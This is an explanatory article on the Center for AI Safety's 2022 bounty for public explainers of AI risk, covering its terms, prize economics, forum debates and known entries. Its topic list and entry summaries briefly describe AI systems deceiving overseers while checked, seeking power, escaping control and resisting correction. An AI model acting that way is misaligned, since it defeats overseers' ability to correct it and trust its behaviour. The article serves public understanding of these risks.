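# The 2022 "$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials" call

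## What the call offered and how it worked

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, offered up to ten payments of $2,000 each to people who could explain AI safety to newcomers. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. CAIS was mostly concerned with very large harms, up to existential risks, of which human extinction is the clearest example. CAIS's *About AI Risk* defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the permanent curtailment of humanity's potential".

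Thomas Woodside, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang announced the offer in *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials* (2022), which they posted on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also included the results of an earlier CAIS contest for very short arguments that AI safety matters.

CAIS was paying for essays, videos and similar materials. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* uses "AI safety bounty" differently, to mean a reward for finding flaws in AI systems, much as software firms pay for bug reports.

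In a 2022 hiring notice, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it wanted a world where most machine-learning (ML) researchers knew the arguments for risks from AI and a good share of them worked on safety. The bounty addressed one obstacle to that goal. A newcomer who wondered why anyone worried about existential risk from AI might have to read whole books or very long series of posts, because there were few good short introductions and some of those were out of date.

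LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better and took up AI risk early. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. In the days before the call, the EA Forum carried posts on deworming trials, judicial delay in India and a possible US agency for advanced AI, while LessWrong carried alignment research, a weekly Covid bulletin and tips for running meetups. Many readers of both sites already knew the case for AI risk. CAIS used the forums to find writers, but most of the audience it hoped to reach did not read them.

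### The terms

The bounty ran from 4 August to 31 December 2022. (LessWrong dates the post 5 August, presumably because of the time difference with California.) CAIS judged entries at its own discretion and on a rolling basis, so it could pay winners before the deadline. Ten winners would exhaust the $20,000. If the money ran out early, the organisers promised to edit the post and notify everyone who had registered interest through a form.

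The call offered bounties in the strict sense, with a fixed payment for each entry that met a quality standard, though the organisers also used the words "competition" and "winners". At least one reader asked whether every qualifying entry would get $20,000 or a single winner would take it all. An organiser changed the title to say "$20k in bounties" and explained that the money would go to high-quality entries, "roughly, material that we would actually be interested in using for outreach". This is the most concrete description of the standard in the call or the discussion under it. The organisers named no judges and published no scoring scheme.

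Because awards were made on a rolling basis, entrants had some reason to submit early. A writer who spent the autumn polishing a piece risked ten others winning awards first. How much this mattered depended on how quickly good entries came in, which no entrant could know.

People could enter in several ways:

- They could publish something new after 4 August 2022, anywhere from a blog to an academic venue.
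- They could post on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the Alignment Forum (a more technical sister site of LessWrong) under the tag "AI Safety Public Materials".
- They could submit other media. CAIS mentioned YouTube videos, podcasts, visual art and infographics.
- They could send a link to existing material that CAIS did not already know. If the piece won, the person who had found it would get a "nominal" prize, of a size that CAIS left open.

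Entrants had to be over 18 and to warrant that the work was their own. The second condition seems inconsistent with the finder's prize and probably came from standard contest terms. Winners paid their own taxes and gave the sponsor a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to reprint the work, with credit to the author but not necessarily a link to the original. The terms posted on the EA Forum barred employees and contractors of CAIS from winning, while those on LessWrong barred employees and contractors of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose philanthropic fund first paid for the bounty.

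### What counted as a public explainer

An entry had to be "publicly understandable", and it had to be an "explainer". The Center for AI Safety defined both terms.

To count as publicly understandable, a piece had to be clear to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety and had never read LessWrong or the EA Forum. Both forums use a lot of jargon, so an essay that mentioned "mesa-optimizers" without explaining them would fail, however accurate it was. Writers could assume knowledge of deep learning and the mathematics behind it. A piece full of loss functions and gradients could pass if an ML researcher with no background in safety could follow it, even if the general public could not.

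CAIS defined an explainer as a "piece of writing" that digests existing research and ideas into one coherent account and draws on more than one source. A summary of a single paper did not qualify, however clear it was. Neither did a report of a new experiment, since CAIS was not paying for original research. A video that drew on several sources could qualify, because the list of accepted media shows that CAIS used "piece of writing" loosely.

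The rule about several sources came up in the comments on LessWrong. One reader advised anyone hoping to win to make bullet-point summaries of the example works CAIS had listed. The organisers were doubtful, because they did not want submissions that merely rephrased a single earlier work. The reader replied that the summaries were notes to avoid forgetting anything useful, and added that constantly thinking about the audience, and even finding test readers, was a fairly reliable way to get such a piece right.

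Someone on the EA Forum asked whether explainers of AI safety risks for specialists would count, such as one about economics for economists or one about medicine for doctors. Nobody answered directly in the comments. Going by the call's wording, such a piece seems eligible if it deals with large-scale harm, so a guide to diagnostic errors in hospital software, for example, probably would not qualify.

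CAIS set no length, but expected most winning entries to take less than 30 minutes to read, watch or listen to, which is roughly 7,000 words at an ordinary reading speed. CAIS also said that it would not pay for work it believed to be false or misleading, though it might disagree with some claims in a winning piece. The judges were left to decide whether a claim was false or merely one they disputed, which is hard to do in a field that consists largely of forecasts.

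### Topics and model works

The organisers suggested two kinds of piece: executive summaries of the overall case for AI safety, and introductions to a particular area that summarised the existing work and discussed how much the area mattered. For the second kind they listed eight topics of special interest:

- Deception and deceptive alignment: a system behaves well while people are checking it because that helps it to pursue some other aim later.
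- Power-seeking behavior: a system acquires resources or influence because these are useful for almost any goal.
- Emergent goals, intrasystem goals and mesa-optimization: aims that nobody wrote down appear during training or among the parts of a larger system. In mesa-optimization, training produces a model that itself plans towards an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.
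- Weaponization: people use AI to attack others, for example with automated cyberattacks.
- The "enfeeblement problem": people hand over so many tasks to machines that they lose the skill, and perhaps the will, to run their own affairs.
- Eroded epistemics: persuasive AI makes it harder for a society to work out what is true.
- Proxy misspecification: a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as clicks in place of satisfaction, and the two come apart.
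- Value lock-in: powerful AI lets one group, or one generation, fix its values in place for a very long time.

About half of these concern what a system might do against its makers' wishes. The others concern what people might do with AI, or what relying on it might do to them. CAIS would also consider any other explainer that offered a valuable perspective on large-scale or existential risk. One reader considered writing about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, because popular introductions tended to omit it.

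*$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* also lists examples of public materials that CAIS valued, seven by one LessWrong reader's count. One is an "AI risk executive summary" from 2014. This is probably a text that Stuart Armstrong posted on LessWrong in April of that year, or an earlier version, *AI risk, executive summary*, which condensed the case into two pages that could be handed to journalists. Other examples are the YouTube channel of Robert Miles, a science communicator focused on AI safety, and *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, a Vox article whose web address is dated December 2018 and which the EA Handbook linked to in 2020.

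CAIS's examples took very different forms: a handout, a video channel and a long piece of explanatory journalism. CAIS acknowledged these differences and noted that the examples did not always agree with one another. This gave entrants a lot of freedom but little indication of which form was most likely to win.

### Was $2,000 enough?

The first comment on the EA Forum praised the idea and suggested a higher bounty. The commenter estimated that a "super amazing" post could take more than 100 hours, which would put the pay below $20 an hour. The organisers did not reply to this.

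An entrant's expected hourly pay is $2,000 times the chance of winning, divided by the hours of work. For 100 hours of work, that is $20 an hour if winning is certain. If 30 equally good entries compete for the ten awards, each has a one-in-three chance, and the expected pay drops to about $6.70 an hour.

| Hours of work | Certain to win | One chance in three | One chance in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
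| 20 | $100 an hour | $33 | $10 |
| 50 | $40 an hour | $13 | $4 |
| 100 | $20 an hour | $6.70 | $2 |

The bounty looks low for an exceptional piece but decent for a competent one by somebody who already knows the subject. It is hard to say which comparison is fairer. CAIS wanted something most people could finish in half an hour that needed no original research, and 100 hours was one reader's guess about the very best work.

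That reader's second argument seems stronger. If a few outstanding pieces have most of the impact, those are the ones to encourage, and a flat payment does this badly. Suppose 20 hours of work give a writer a one-in-three chance of an award, and another 80 hours make it certain. The extra 80 hours raise the expected payment by about $1,330, or less than $17 an hour. Further improvement earns nothing, because the best entry gets the same amount as one that barely qualifies.

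Raising the bounty alone would not have solved this. With the total fixed at $20,000, paying $4,000 each would mean five winners instead of ten, so the average entrant would expect the same amount. CAIS would have needed either more money or a larger prize for the best work. A larger prize would require judges to rank entries, and the organisers had just declined to rank the winners of their arguments contest, saying they lacked the data to do it accurately.

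Later that month, Peter Wildeford made a more general version of the complaint in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (2022). He argued that prizes are often too small to give entrants a worthwhile expected return. Even when the average return is good, he wrote, most people cannot afford to rely on such uncertain income, and some lack the savings to work unpaid until the judges decide. He was writing about the many prizes then running in effective altruism and did not single out this one, but his points also apply to it.

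Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) describes prizes as a way to minimise the funder's risk, since the funder pays only for success. In the case with 30 entries, CAIS pays for ten pieces and 20 writers work unpaid. Wildeford also saw it as a merit of prizes that a finished piece is easier to judge than a proposal.

CAIS's design does fairly well on one of Wildeford's points, because smaller sums spread more widely suit people who dislike risk. With 30 equal entrants, a single $20,000 prize and ten $2,000 bounties have the same expected value, but the single prize leaves 29 people with nothing and the bounties leave 20. Wildeford also recommended paying for milestones, giving promising entrants money to start with, and rewarding honourable mentions, none of which CAIS offered. The closest it came was offering to connect people interested in similar work. One self-described non-expert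 wanted that kind of help and proposed to interview a specialist over a call or two and then write up the explanation, reasoning that an outsider can better tell what newcomers will not understand.

Wildeford noted that prizes also give winners a credential and can nudge people into doing what they would have been happy to do anyway. For someone who already meant to write an introduction to AI risk, $2,000 was a bonus, and the hourly rate mattered much less. But the sum would not attract skilled writers with other paid work, whom a call for clear public writing might especially want.

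### Who would read the entries?

Another reader on the EA Forum asked who the audience was and where CAIS planned to publish. The reader said that an explainer for Vox, a report for the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank), an academic paper and a PDF attached to an email are different kinds of writing, and that the venue might affect the impact as much as anything else.

The organisers said they expected the best entries to suit either "smart people who don't know about ML, or ML researchers". More specialised pieces were welcome, but general ones could later inspire specialised ones. The organisers did not expect entries to have been published before submission. CAIS might help some authors publish, put work on its own website or adapt it for use elsewhere, but did not guarantee any of this.

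This answers the question only in part, because the two audiences need different texts. An ML researcher is likely to want technical detail and distrust loose analogies, while an intelligent outsider needs the analogies and cannot follow the detail. A writer could pick either audience but had no way to tell which text the judges needed more. Wildeford also warned that people who set prizes often think they have explained what they want when they have not, and that entrants waste their time as a result. CAIS had done more than many to prevent this by providing definitions, topics and examples. However, its working standard was whether CAIS itself would use the piece for outreach, which depended on plans that entrants had not seen.

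A third reader concluded from the list of accepted submissions that authors would have to publish and publicise their own work, and the organisers did not contradict this. For many entrants, the easiest way to publish was a forum post under the required tag, which LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* describes as meant for posts that inform people "outside the AI Alignment community". An author could meet every condition this way and win $2,000 with a piece that almost no newcomer had yet read. The reprint licence allowed CAIS to distribute the piece more widely but did not require it to.

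## The case for paying for public explainers, and the case against

CAIS gave its reasons for the bounty in a few paragraphs at the top of the call. The sharpest objections to this kind of spending came about three months earlier, when CAIS asked the same forums for very short arguments that AI safety matters. Some of those objections also apply to half-hour explainers.

### The argument in the call

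The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that very few of the technologists, ML researchers and policymakers who think about AI give serious thought to existential safety. CAIS expected this to reduce the amount of good research, and possibly to make the solutions researchers do find harder to put into use. Even if somebody invents a reliable way to make an AI system safe, the companies that build such systems still have to decide that it is worth the cost and the delay.

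Thomas Woodside, who posts on LessWrong as ThomasW, supplied this part of the argument in a comment on another post. He did not think highly reliable AI would come purely from people who post on LessWrong, because they were few and had little money. He wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Meta could all invest far more in safety than they did, and he expected companies to do so if they became concerned.

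CAIS then turned to the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public without others dismissing them. It acknowledged that there was no single solution, but argued that more public discussion of AI risk could help shift the window towards taking safety seriously. CAIS did not explain how, but presumably researchers who worry about extinction are more willing to say so when their colleagues have already met the idea in a respectable source, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Good short introductions were scarce, so it made sense to pay people to write more.

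The claim that few people take the problem seriously depends on what "seriously" means. One entry in the earlier contest quoted the philosopher Toby Ord on a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, in which 48 percent thought society should give AI safety research more priority and 12 percent thought it should give less. Half put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome at 5 percent or more. Another entry estimated that only about 150 people worked on AI safety full time. If both are roughly right, many researchers already agreed that there was a risk but were not working on it full time, and it is less obvious that an introduction would persuade them to.

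### The comparison with AGI

CAIS hoped that fewer people would dismiss AI safety, and it pointed to a similar change in attitudes toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had recently recalled that 10 to 12 years earlier the idea of AGI was "lunatic fringe". He said researchers would roll their eyes and leave when someone raised it, but fewer did so every year.

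CAIS credited the change to increased AI capabilities and the major labs' public relations efforts, which weakens the case for paying for explainers. Explainers can't make AI more capable, and $20,000 buys very little publicity compared with a large company's budget. CAIS said only that conscious efforts to increase public understanding "could have a similar effect", which is more a hope than an inference from the AGI case.

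Believing that AGI is possible is also different from believing that it is dangerous. CAIS took the Legg quotation from a winning entry in its contest. The entry begins with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who in the 1960s described a machine that could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good added that people would need to know how to keep such a machine under control. The entrant wrote that far more people now took this concern seriously, and gave Legg's remark as the example. But Legg was talking about whether people scoffed at AGI, and someone can stop scoffing and still expect AGI to be safe.

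A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that capability gains make people curious about AI and explainers affect what they then read. CAIS came close to saying this when it wrote that surprising progress could make discussion of existential safety more possible, but that there was little for newcomers to read. On this view, the bounty prepared for the attention that capability gains would bring.

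The timing fits that reading. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month before the bounty closed, and by mid-2023 people were asking in a LessWrong thread, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, why nobody had been ready to engage with the wider world. One commenter had anticipated wider interest in AI in 2022. He expected language models to do well enough on MMLU, a broad exam, for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine. He had also noticed well-connected people at a party becoming anxious about AI, and he cut back his technical work as a result. Others thought the question was unfair because the community had been tiny and some of its members had been making videos or writing journalism for years.

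### The arguments competition

The earlier contest, *[$20K In Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition*, ran from 26 April to 27 May 2022. The organisers offered $20,000, which they expected to split among roughly 20 to 40 entries. They wanted paragraphs of any length or one-liners of 25 words or fewer, and they described three audiences: policymakers, who might not follow technical detail; technology executives, who would want to know how an argument affected whom they funded and hired; and ML researchers, who knew the technology well and might have "previously encountered talk of x-risk" without feeling compelled to act.

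People could submit quotations, as long as they gave the source, or adapt other people's entries. CAIS might pay both the original author and the person who found the text. Factual claims needed a source, and misleading arguments were not allowed. The judges would look for effectiveness and "epistemic soundness". The organisers also planned to test arguments on each audience, and promised a second competition in about a month for longer "AI risk executive summaries". The August explainer bounty seems to be that competition.

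The entries varied widely. Several compared people to ants whose nest lies in the path of a building project, and one paraphrased Eminem. Another was about Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck company whose founder said that investors preferred new features to a thousandfold improvement in safety. One entry was meant to correct the impression that everyone who works on AI risk expects disaster. It cited crowd forecasts of about a 2.5 percent chance that AI causes extinction this century, and argued that even this risk was worth reducing.

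The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) received more than 800 submissions. Twenty-nine volunteers helped select the best, staff reviewed and fact-checked them, and in August CAIS released the top 80 or so. Prizes varied and averaged about $250. CAIS tried to sort the released entries into categories but gave up because so many fit several.

### Paying for one side of an argument

The contest drew 518 comments on LessWrong. Many are entries, because commenting was one of the two ways to submit, but the comments also include a long argument about the contest itself.

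The case against began with a reader who called the project "epistemically absolutely awful", meaning that it was a terrible way to arrive at true beliefs. CAIS was paying for arguments "explicitly optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", for one side only, and was asking for one-liners. The worry is that false claims can also be convincing. Judges who choose the arguments that move people most will tend to choose some that rely on tricks, which would work just as well for the opposite conclusion. Slogans are particularly vulnerable to this because they have no room for premises that a listener could check.

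An organiser replied that CAIS wanted "the subset of sound arguments that are also effective". This is reasonable if the judges can tell which arguments are sound. But people tend to scrutinise arguments less when they already accept the conclusion, and CAIS's checks missed the slip in the Legg entry.

An exchange on the EA Forum shows how a doubtful claim can spread. One entrant wrote that most AI experts think advanced AI is much more likely than climate change to wipe out human life. A reader doubted this. The entrant had taken the claim from an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper and assumed she was summarising a study, but her link led to a paper that appeared only to summarise various risks. The entrant agreed that the wording might need softening. Piper's sentence was also posted in the thread as a one-liner for policymakers, with no caveat. No one was trying to mislead, and the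 open thread exposed the problem, but a policymaker who heard only the one-liner would not have seen those doubts.

One reader wanted CAIS to give half the money to good arguments against working on AI safety now, such as the argument that early effort is less valuable because more capable models may later help people think about the problem. Another objected to spending money on "rhetorically optimised tools for the other side", since the two sides' materials might cancel out. Someone replied that this would happen only if both sides had equally good arguments, and that if AI really is dangerous, the case for danger should win a fair debate.

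A different proposal was to pay for refutations of the posted entries. One organiser was open to accepting arguments on either side and promised to raise the idea with the group. Another said that CAIS wanted the prizes to reflect what was useful for its planned outreach projects, and was not trying to host a debate within the community about whether AI risk was real.

One reader made the most interesting suggestion, which was to measure understanding instead of persuasion. CAIS could measure persuasion by asking people how seriously they take AI risk before and after hearing an argument. The reader proposed measuring understanding with a multiple-choice version of an "ideological Turing test", in which people try to answer as a believer in some view would. Someone who hears a good explanation should be able to predict what people worried about AI would say, whether or not they agree. A misleading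 slogan could raise the persuasion score without raising the understanding score. The explainer bounty went some way toward rewarding understanding by asking for a coherent account that drew on several sources, though CAIS did not say that it would test what readers understood.

### The forum's norms

LessWrong reserves its front page for posts that try to explain rather than persuade. The moderators first put the contest there, as they often did with prizes, but moved it to the "personal blog" section, where fewer people would see it, because of the complaint. One reader asked whether the moderators thought more entries would be bad. Someone answered that the move was just standard policy, and the original critic added that he did not take it as a judgment on whether the contest did more good than harm.

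He also did not want CAIS to withdraw the contest. He thought public complaints were a useful deterrent to this sort of project, because people would then take one on only when it was clearly worthwhile.

Others defended the contest more bluntly, arguing that if the world was at risk and persuasion could help save it, people who cared about achieving their goals should persuade. One commenter noted that most movements have people who work on slogans, usually behind closed doors. A critic replied that the same reasoning could excuse anything movements commonly do, including driving out dissidents. He doubted that the contest would do much harm and worried more about the attitude behind the defence. That seems right, since a habit of excusing weak arguments for a good cause is more likely to corrupt a forum than eighty short arguments are.

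Woodside (ThomasW) later wrote that "nearly all submissions were not very good" and that the results were less useful than he had hoped, though some ideas and anecdotes had inspired or been used in other work. He said CAIS had never meant to use the contest for direct outreach and had not done so. This seems inconsistent with the April announcement, which said the goal was short-form content "for outreach" to the three audiences. He may have meant that the entries were raw material for longer pieces, which is how CAIS described them in August.

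He thought it fair for LessWrong to apply such norms to research, but said the hostile reception had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do advocacy that many on the site later saw as necessary. This is plausible, although he named nobody who had held back. The explainer bounty got a quiet reception. Its nine comments on LessWrong were mostly about the contest's results and how to win, even though it also paid for only one side. CAIS wanted material it could use for outreach and was unlikely to use a piece concluding that the risk was overblown.

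### Outreach can backfire

The Center for AI Safety itself warned in the August post that any broader outreach carries risks and that people who do it should know their audience. It asked anyone who planned to use the winning arguments in public to get in touch first. Some entries show why. One contestant explained that he used storytelling because the politicians he knew were not in the slightest interested in complicated facts, and a politician who sensed that attitude might well stop listening.

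Woodside had similar doubts about his own side. Posting as ThomasW in a discussion of AI strategy, he wrote that he was not excited about lots of inexperienced people suddenly attempting big things. He was sometimes unsure whether even people he trusted were doing good or harm, but he still thought they had to try.

The forum user mic developed the worry in *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023), which dealt mainly with university clubs, retreats and workshops. The organizers want to get others working on AI safety, so they have less incentive to check whether their arguments hold up, and many are not experts. They may cite a survey in which researchers give some chance of catastrophe but not mention how widely experts disagree. Newcomers in a reading group may skim the texts, defer to the discussion leader and accept a conclusion they could not defend.

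Mic argued that researchers who start from a wrong account of the danger may work on useless solutions, and that ML researchers will notice if a speaker cannot answer common objections. Mic advised organisers to write out each argument in detail, check its technical claims with someone who knows ML, and ask participants to argue both for and against it. Mic also advised against conversations aimed at persuading people. Mic admitted that getting the arguments right might matter less than it seemed, since people can perhaps do useful work without fully understanding why it is important.

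An explainer can follow most of this advice more easily than a one-liner can, because it has room for objections and for the range of expert opinion. However, CAIS did not require writers to include either.

### The cruxes

The case for paying for explainers depends largely on whether a shortage of them was what held people back. There is some evidence of a shortage, since the LessWrong page for public materials includes requests for a good introduction from October and December 2022, and another from May 2023. But the page also lists introductions from before the bounty, so the difficulty may have been finding a suitable one. A researcher who has heard the argument and rejected it also needs an answer to a particular objection, which a general introduction may not contain.

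People also disagree about whether paying for persuasion damages honest inquiry. Those who think it harmless tend to see outreach as separate from research. In their view, the community has reached its conclusion and now only has to communicate it. Critics doubt this separation holds, because the people who write the slogans also take part in the research debate, and newcomers who join because of a bad argument bring it with them. On either view, an explainer that states the objections fairly does much less damage. It may also persuade fewer people, though how many fewer is an empirical question.

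The last disagreement is about whom the materials should address. ML researchers matter most if the aim is better research, but writing for everyone makes more sense if the aim is to shift the Overton window, since researchers and officials also respond to what the people around them consider respectable. CAIS wanted to do both and let writers choose their audience.

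## What was submitted and what is known of the awards

CAIS does not seem to have published a list of entries, but writers on the forums announced at least four of their posts as entries: two long introductions to AI risk, a short summary for the general public and an essay about a single technical problem. The total could be much higher, because anyone who published elsewhere could send CAIS a link privately.

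### An introduction for everyone

*AI Risk Intro 1: Advanced AI Might Be Very Bad* appeared on 11 September 2022 and assumes no prior knowledge. LessWrong lists its reading time as 30 minutes, and CAIS expected most winners to take less than that. A sequel about solving the problem takes another 27 minutes.

The paper opens with ordinary programming rather than theory. A programmer breaks a task such as chess into steps so simple that a computer can follow them blindly. The paper calls this "executable logic" and calls machine learning "executable statistics". In machine learning, the programmer sets up a very large equation with unknown numbers and fills them in at random. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers repeatedly, each time in the direction that makes the system slightly better at its task.

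Much of the later argument depends on this description. When training ends, the developers know that the system does well on the training examples, but not what it has learned. Many different settings of the numbers would do equally well on those examples, and some of them would make the system do something unwanted in other situations. The paper supports this with real cases in which a system found a loophole in the way its developers had specified the task.

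The rest of the piece claims that AGI could well arrive within a century, that its goals may not match human ones, and that such a mismatch would probably end in catastrophe. It supports the first claim with a 2022 survey of ML researchers, which implied even odds of machines outperforming human workers at every task within 37 years. It supports the second by explaining the orthogonality thesis, and adds that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

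They also treat the opposing view more fairly than CAIS had asked. They consider the obvious objection that Google Maps is useful without having goals, so future AI might not have any either. They reply that systems which pursue goals should be more competitive. But they admit that nobody knows what future AI will look like, and they mention Eric Drexler's alternative, in which many separate AI systems provide services to people.

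Readers disagreed about the piece's length and technical level. One called it "both too technical and not technical enough" and thought it required too much attention before making its initial argument, but could not suggest a fix. Another thought the median college student could follow it, and proposed hiding most of the text so that people could open only the parts they doubted. A third thought it had to be long because current software is so slow and defective that a dangerously capable system is hard to imagine. The first reader accepted some of this but still wanted an opening that justified the length.

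Hiding the detail seems the most promising of these ideas, since an ML researcher and a newcomer need different parts explained. The authors had taken a small step towards this by telling readers who already understood machine learning that they could skip the first part.

The authors originally opened by writing that if civilisation were destroyed this century, advanced AI would be the most likely cause. They called this a bold claim on a planet with climate change, over ten thousand nuclear weapons and Vladimir Putin. A commenter warned that anyone familiar with government or nuclear weapons would take the joke as a sign of naivety, and that officials are wary of anything resembling propaganda.

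The authors were puzzled by this. They had meant the line to be mildly funny, they liked to state provocative claims openly, and they had discussed the opening with several other people without finding a fundamental problem. They cut the comparison anyway, along with every mention of threats other than AI, and said they still had no general rule for avoiding similar mistakes. Test readers are useful, but probably only if some of them resemble the intended audience.

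In a follow-up comment, apparently the same person wrote that mentioning Putin worked very well with most people, but that talking that way in Washington could damage a career. The commenter said people there had lost interest in talking after hearing "Big Data", which they took for a buzzword. If that is right, the authors cut a line that helped with general readers so that officials would keep reading. Another commenter doubted that senior decision-makers would read the piece and thought it was for advisers and junior engineers. The cut still makes sense in that case, because an adviser has to worry about what the boss will think.

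The authors had defined an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operators want. One reader pointed out that operators might tell such a system to destroy something, and became more worried about what people would do with AI. CAIS's list of topics included weaponization, so this was a reasonable thing to learn from an explainer, but the authors had mostly written about systems with the wrong goals.

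### An explainer for non-technical readers

*Public Explainer on AI as an Existential Risk* is written for intelligent people without a technical background and is meant to take about 20 minutes to read. It states at the start that it puts ease of understanding ahead of technical precision. It tries to show that each disaster it describes is likely enough to take very seriously given the stakes, not that any particular one is likely.

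The explainer begins with competition between the United States and China and with familiar problems such as biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. In one of the four scenarios that follow, AI improves so fast that a superhuman system escapes control before anyone has worked out how to give it safe goals. The writer compares this to ants that invent humans and tell them to make lots of food. The humans plant a farm and water it, which floods the colony. They have nothing against the ants and are doing roughly what the ants asked.

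Another scenario unfolds gradually and draws heavily on posts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. AI systems run factories, then design the factories, and people eventually judge the whole arrangement by the results they can measure. Faked earnings reports then do as well as real ones. People add automated auditors, and more auditors to check those, until nobody understands the system well enough to change course. The writer also covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Together, the scenarios touch on deception, power-seeking, enfeeblement, value lock-in and weaponization, a large part of CAIS's list.

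Thomas Woodside commented on the piece as an organiser, but recused himself from judging it because he knew the writer personally. CAIS had named no judges, but his recusal is some evidence that the organisers did the judging.

Woodside's suggestions were mostly about sources. The explainer relied on a 2014 survey of the 100 most cited living AI scientists, of whom 29 had replied, and he pointed to surveys from 2019 and 2022. He warned that some readers might not accept the 2022 survey because it was not yet a paper. He also advised against citing an older estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at about 10 percent. He thought a source that looked like a paper would carry more weight, and suggested a report by Joe Carlsmith or one of the surveys.

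This is sensible advice for reaching ML researchers, who might wonder why a careers charity was estimating the risk of extinction. It matters less for the explainer's non-technical readers, although a policymaker's staff might check the references. Looking like a paper is also poor evidence that a source is right. Carlsmith's figure was one analyst's judgement, much like the estimate it would replace.

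Woodside also thought there was a typo in a sentence saying that only 17 percent of respondents were "never at least 90% confident" that human-level AI would exist. The writer explained that he meant 17 percent were less than 90 percent confident that it would ever exist. That is about five of the 29 respondents.

The explainer describes an AI system as single-mindedly pursuing a goal that humans specify in a reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training. Another commenter made the more serious objection that the problem is much worse, because nobody would know how to build an AI that pursued a safe goal even if they had found such a goal. A system trained on a reward may end up pursuing something else that happened to earn the same reward.

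The simplification makes the ant story easy to follow, since the ants' only mistake is asking for the wrong thing. But it leaves out a difficulty that many alignment researchers consider central. CAIS had listed a version of that difficulty, mesa-optimization, among its topics. *AI Risk Intro 1* covers the difficulty, which is partly why it takes 50% longer to read.

### Two narrower entries

*AI Safety Executive Summary*, posted on 6 September, had a more modest aim than either introduction. Sean wrote it for a summer reading group at Columbia University and wanted it to be short enough that people might read it. He adopted CAIS's hope that fewer people would roll their eyes at AI safety. He wanted readers to consider it a reasonable thing for somebody to work on, and did not try to persuade them to donate or change careers.

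The piece presents its argument in six bullet points and then expands each one. It avoids jargon and describes many of the dangers as larger versions of familiar problems, such as software bugs and misuse. One commenter thought it would help busy people who otherwise associate advanced AI with the *Terminator* films. In a separate comment, a reader objected to the statement that "experts agree" a Google chatbot was not sentient and suggested softer wording with a link to evidence. Sean had made the claim in a four-word aside, and the extra support would have lengthened a text that appealed mainly because it was short.

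Leon Lang posted *Distribution Shifts and The Importance of AI Safety* on 29 September. He wrote it for people new to AI safety, though he advised them to know some machine learning, and he based the argument on distribution shift. This occurs when a system receives data unlike the data it was trained on, and the system may then behave badly. Today developers can usually notice and fix the fault. Lang argued that once AI does most human work, including research, it will change the world quickly and so keep creating situations it was never trained for. He also argued that people will by then depend on AI too much to switch it off, because any country or company that did so would fall behind.

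A reader asked why people could not keep correcting the system as faults appeared. The argument seemed to need a further step, in which the AI has the wrong goals and resists correction. Lang agreed. He had been picturing a system whose training stops when people start using it. He had also left out explicit goals to keep the essay focused, and put a short account of other safety problems in an appendix. LessWrong lists the essay as a nine-minute read, so there was room for the missing step, but it would have introduced several more ideas to readers who had just learned about distribution shift.

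### Posts that may not have been entries

The tag that CAIS asked entrants to use is a poor guide to who entered. People have applied it to posts from 2014 to 2025, including the call itself. About 15 other tagged posts on LessWrong date from the months when the bounty was open, but three of them are questions asking for reading recommendations, and others are links to a podcast and a Vox article. One tagged summary went up at 7:30 UTC on 1 January 2023, half an hour before midnight in California on the last day of the bounty. It looks like a last-minute entry, but the timing may be a coincidence.

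Karl von Wendt's *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, from 9 October, was plausibly a submission. It is a 20-minute introduction with 48 references, written for scientists and politicians, particularly in Germany and the European Union. It carries the tag and seems to meet CAIS's conditions, but von Wendt does not say in it that he submitted it.

*Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk* is less likely. Its writer made it as a project for ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme, and later revised it with Stephen McAleese. The post contains no mention of the bounty, and it summarises only the Carlsmith report that Woodside had recommended, whereas CAIS wanted work that drew on several sources. Carlsmith breaks an AI catastrophe into six steps, estimates the probability of each one given the steps before it, and multiplies them. The writer's estimates of 75, 90, 55, 85, 50 and 90 percent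 give about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's figure was roughly 5 percent at first and more than 10 percent a year later.

### From FTX to another funder

The money originally came from FTX's philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund. In the LessWrong version of the call, the Center for AI Safety thanked the fund's regranting programme, which let chosen individuals direct some of its grants. Entrants had to agree that FTX would not be liable for any damages from the contest.

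The EA Forum version has no such thanks, and its terms have the Center for AI Safety's name where the LessWrong terms have FTX's. Someone probably edited one copy after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and overlooked the other, though the two may have differed from the start.

The collapse came with almost two months of the bounty left and could easily have ended it. When a reader on LessWrong asked about it, Oliver Zhang, who posts there as ozhang, replied that the bounty was still running and was "now funded by a different source", which he did not name. On the EA Forum, where he posts as Oliver Z, he gave the same answer but did not mention funding.

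He also confirmed on the EA Forum that a competition "was no longer funded" because of the FTX collapse. He made that remark outside the bounty's thread, and CAIS ran several competitions, so it is no reason to think that the bounty permanently lost its funding.

### The missing results

Zhang added in both replies that CAIS had been awarding prizes throughout the bounty and would post the results in January 2023. A reader later asked on LessWrong whether the results were out, but the thread contains no answer. The reader was following up on a question from someone called Leon, who may have been Leon Lang, one of the entrants.

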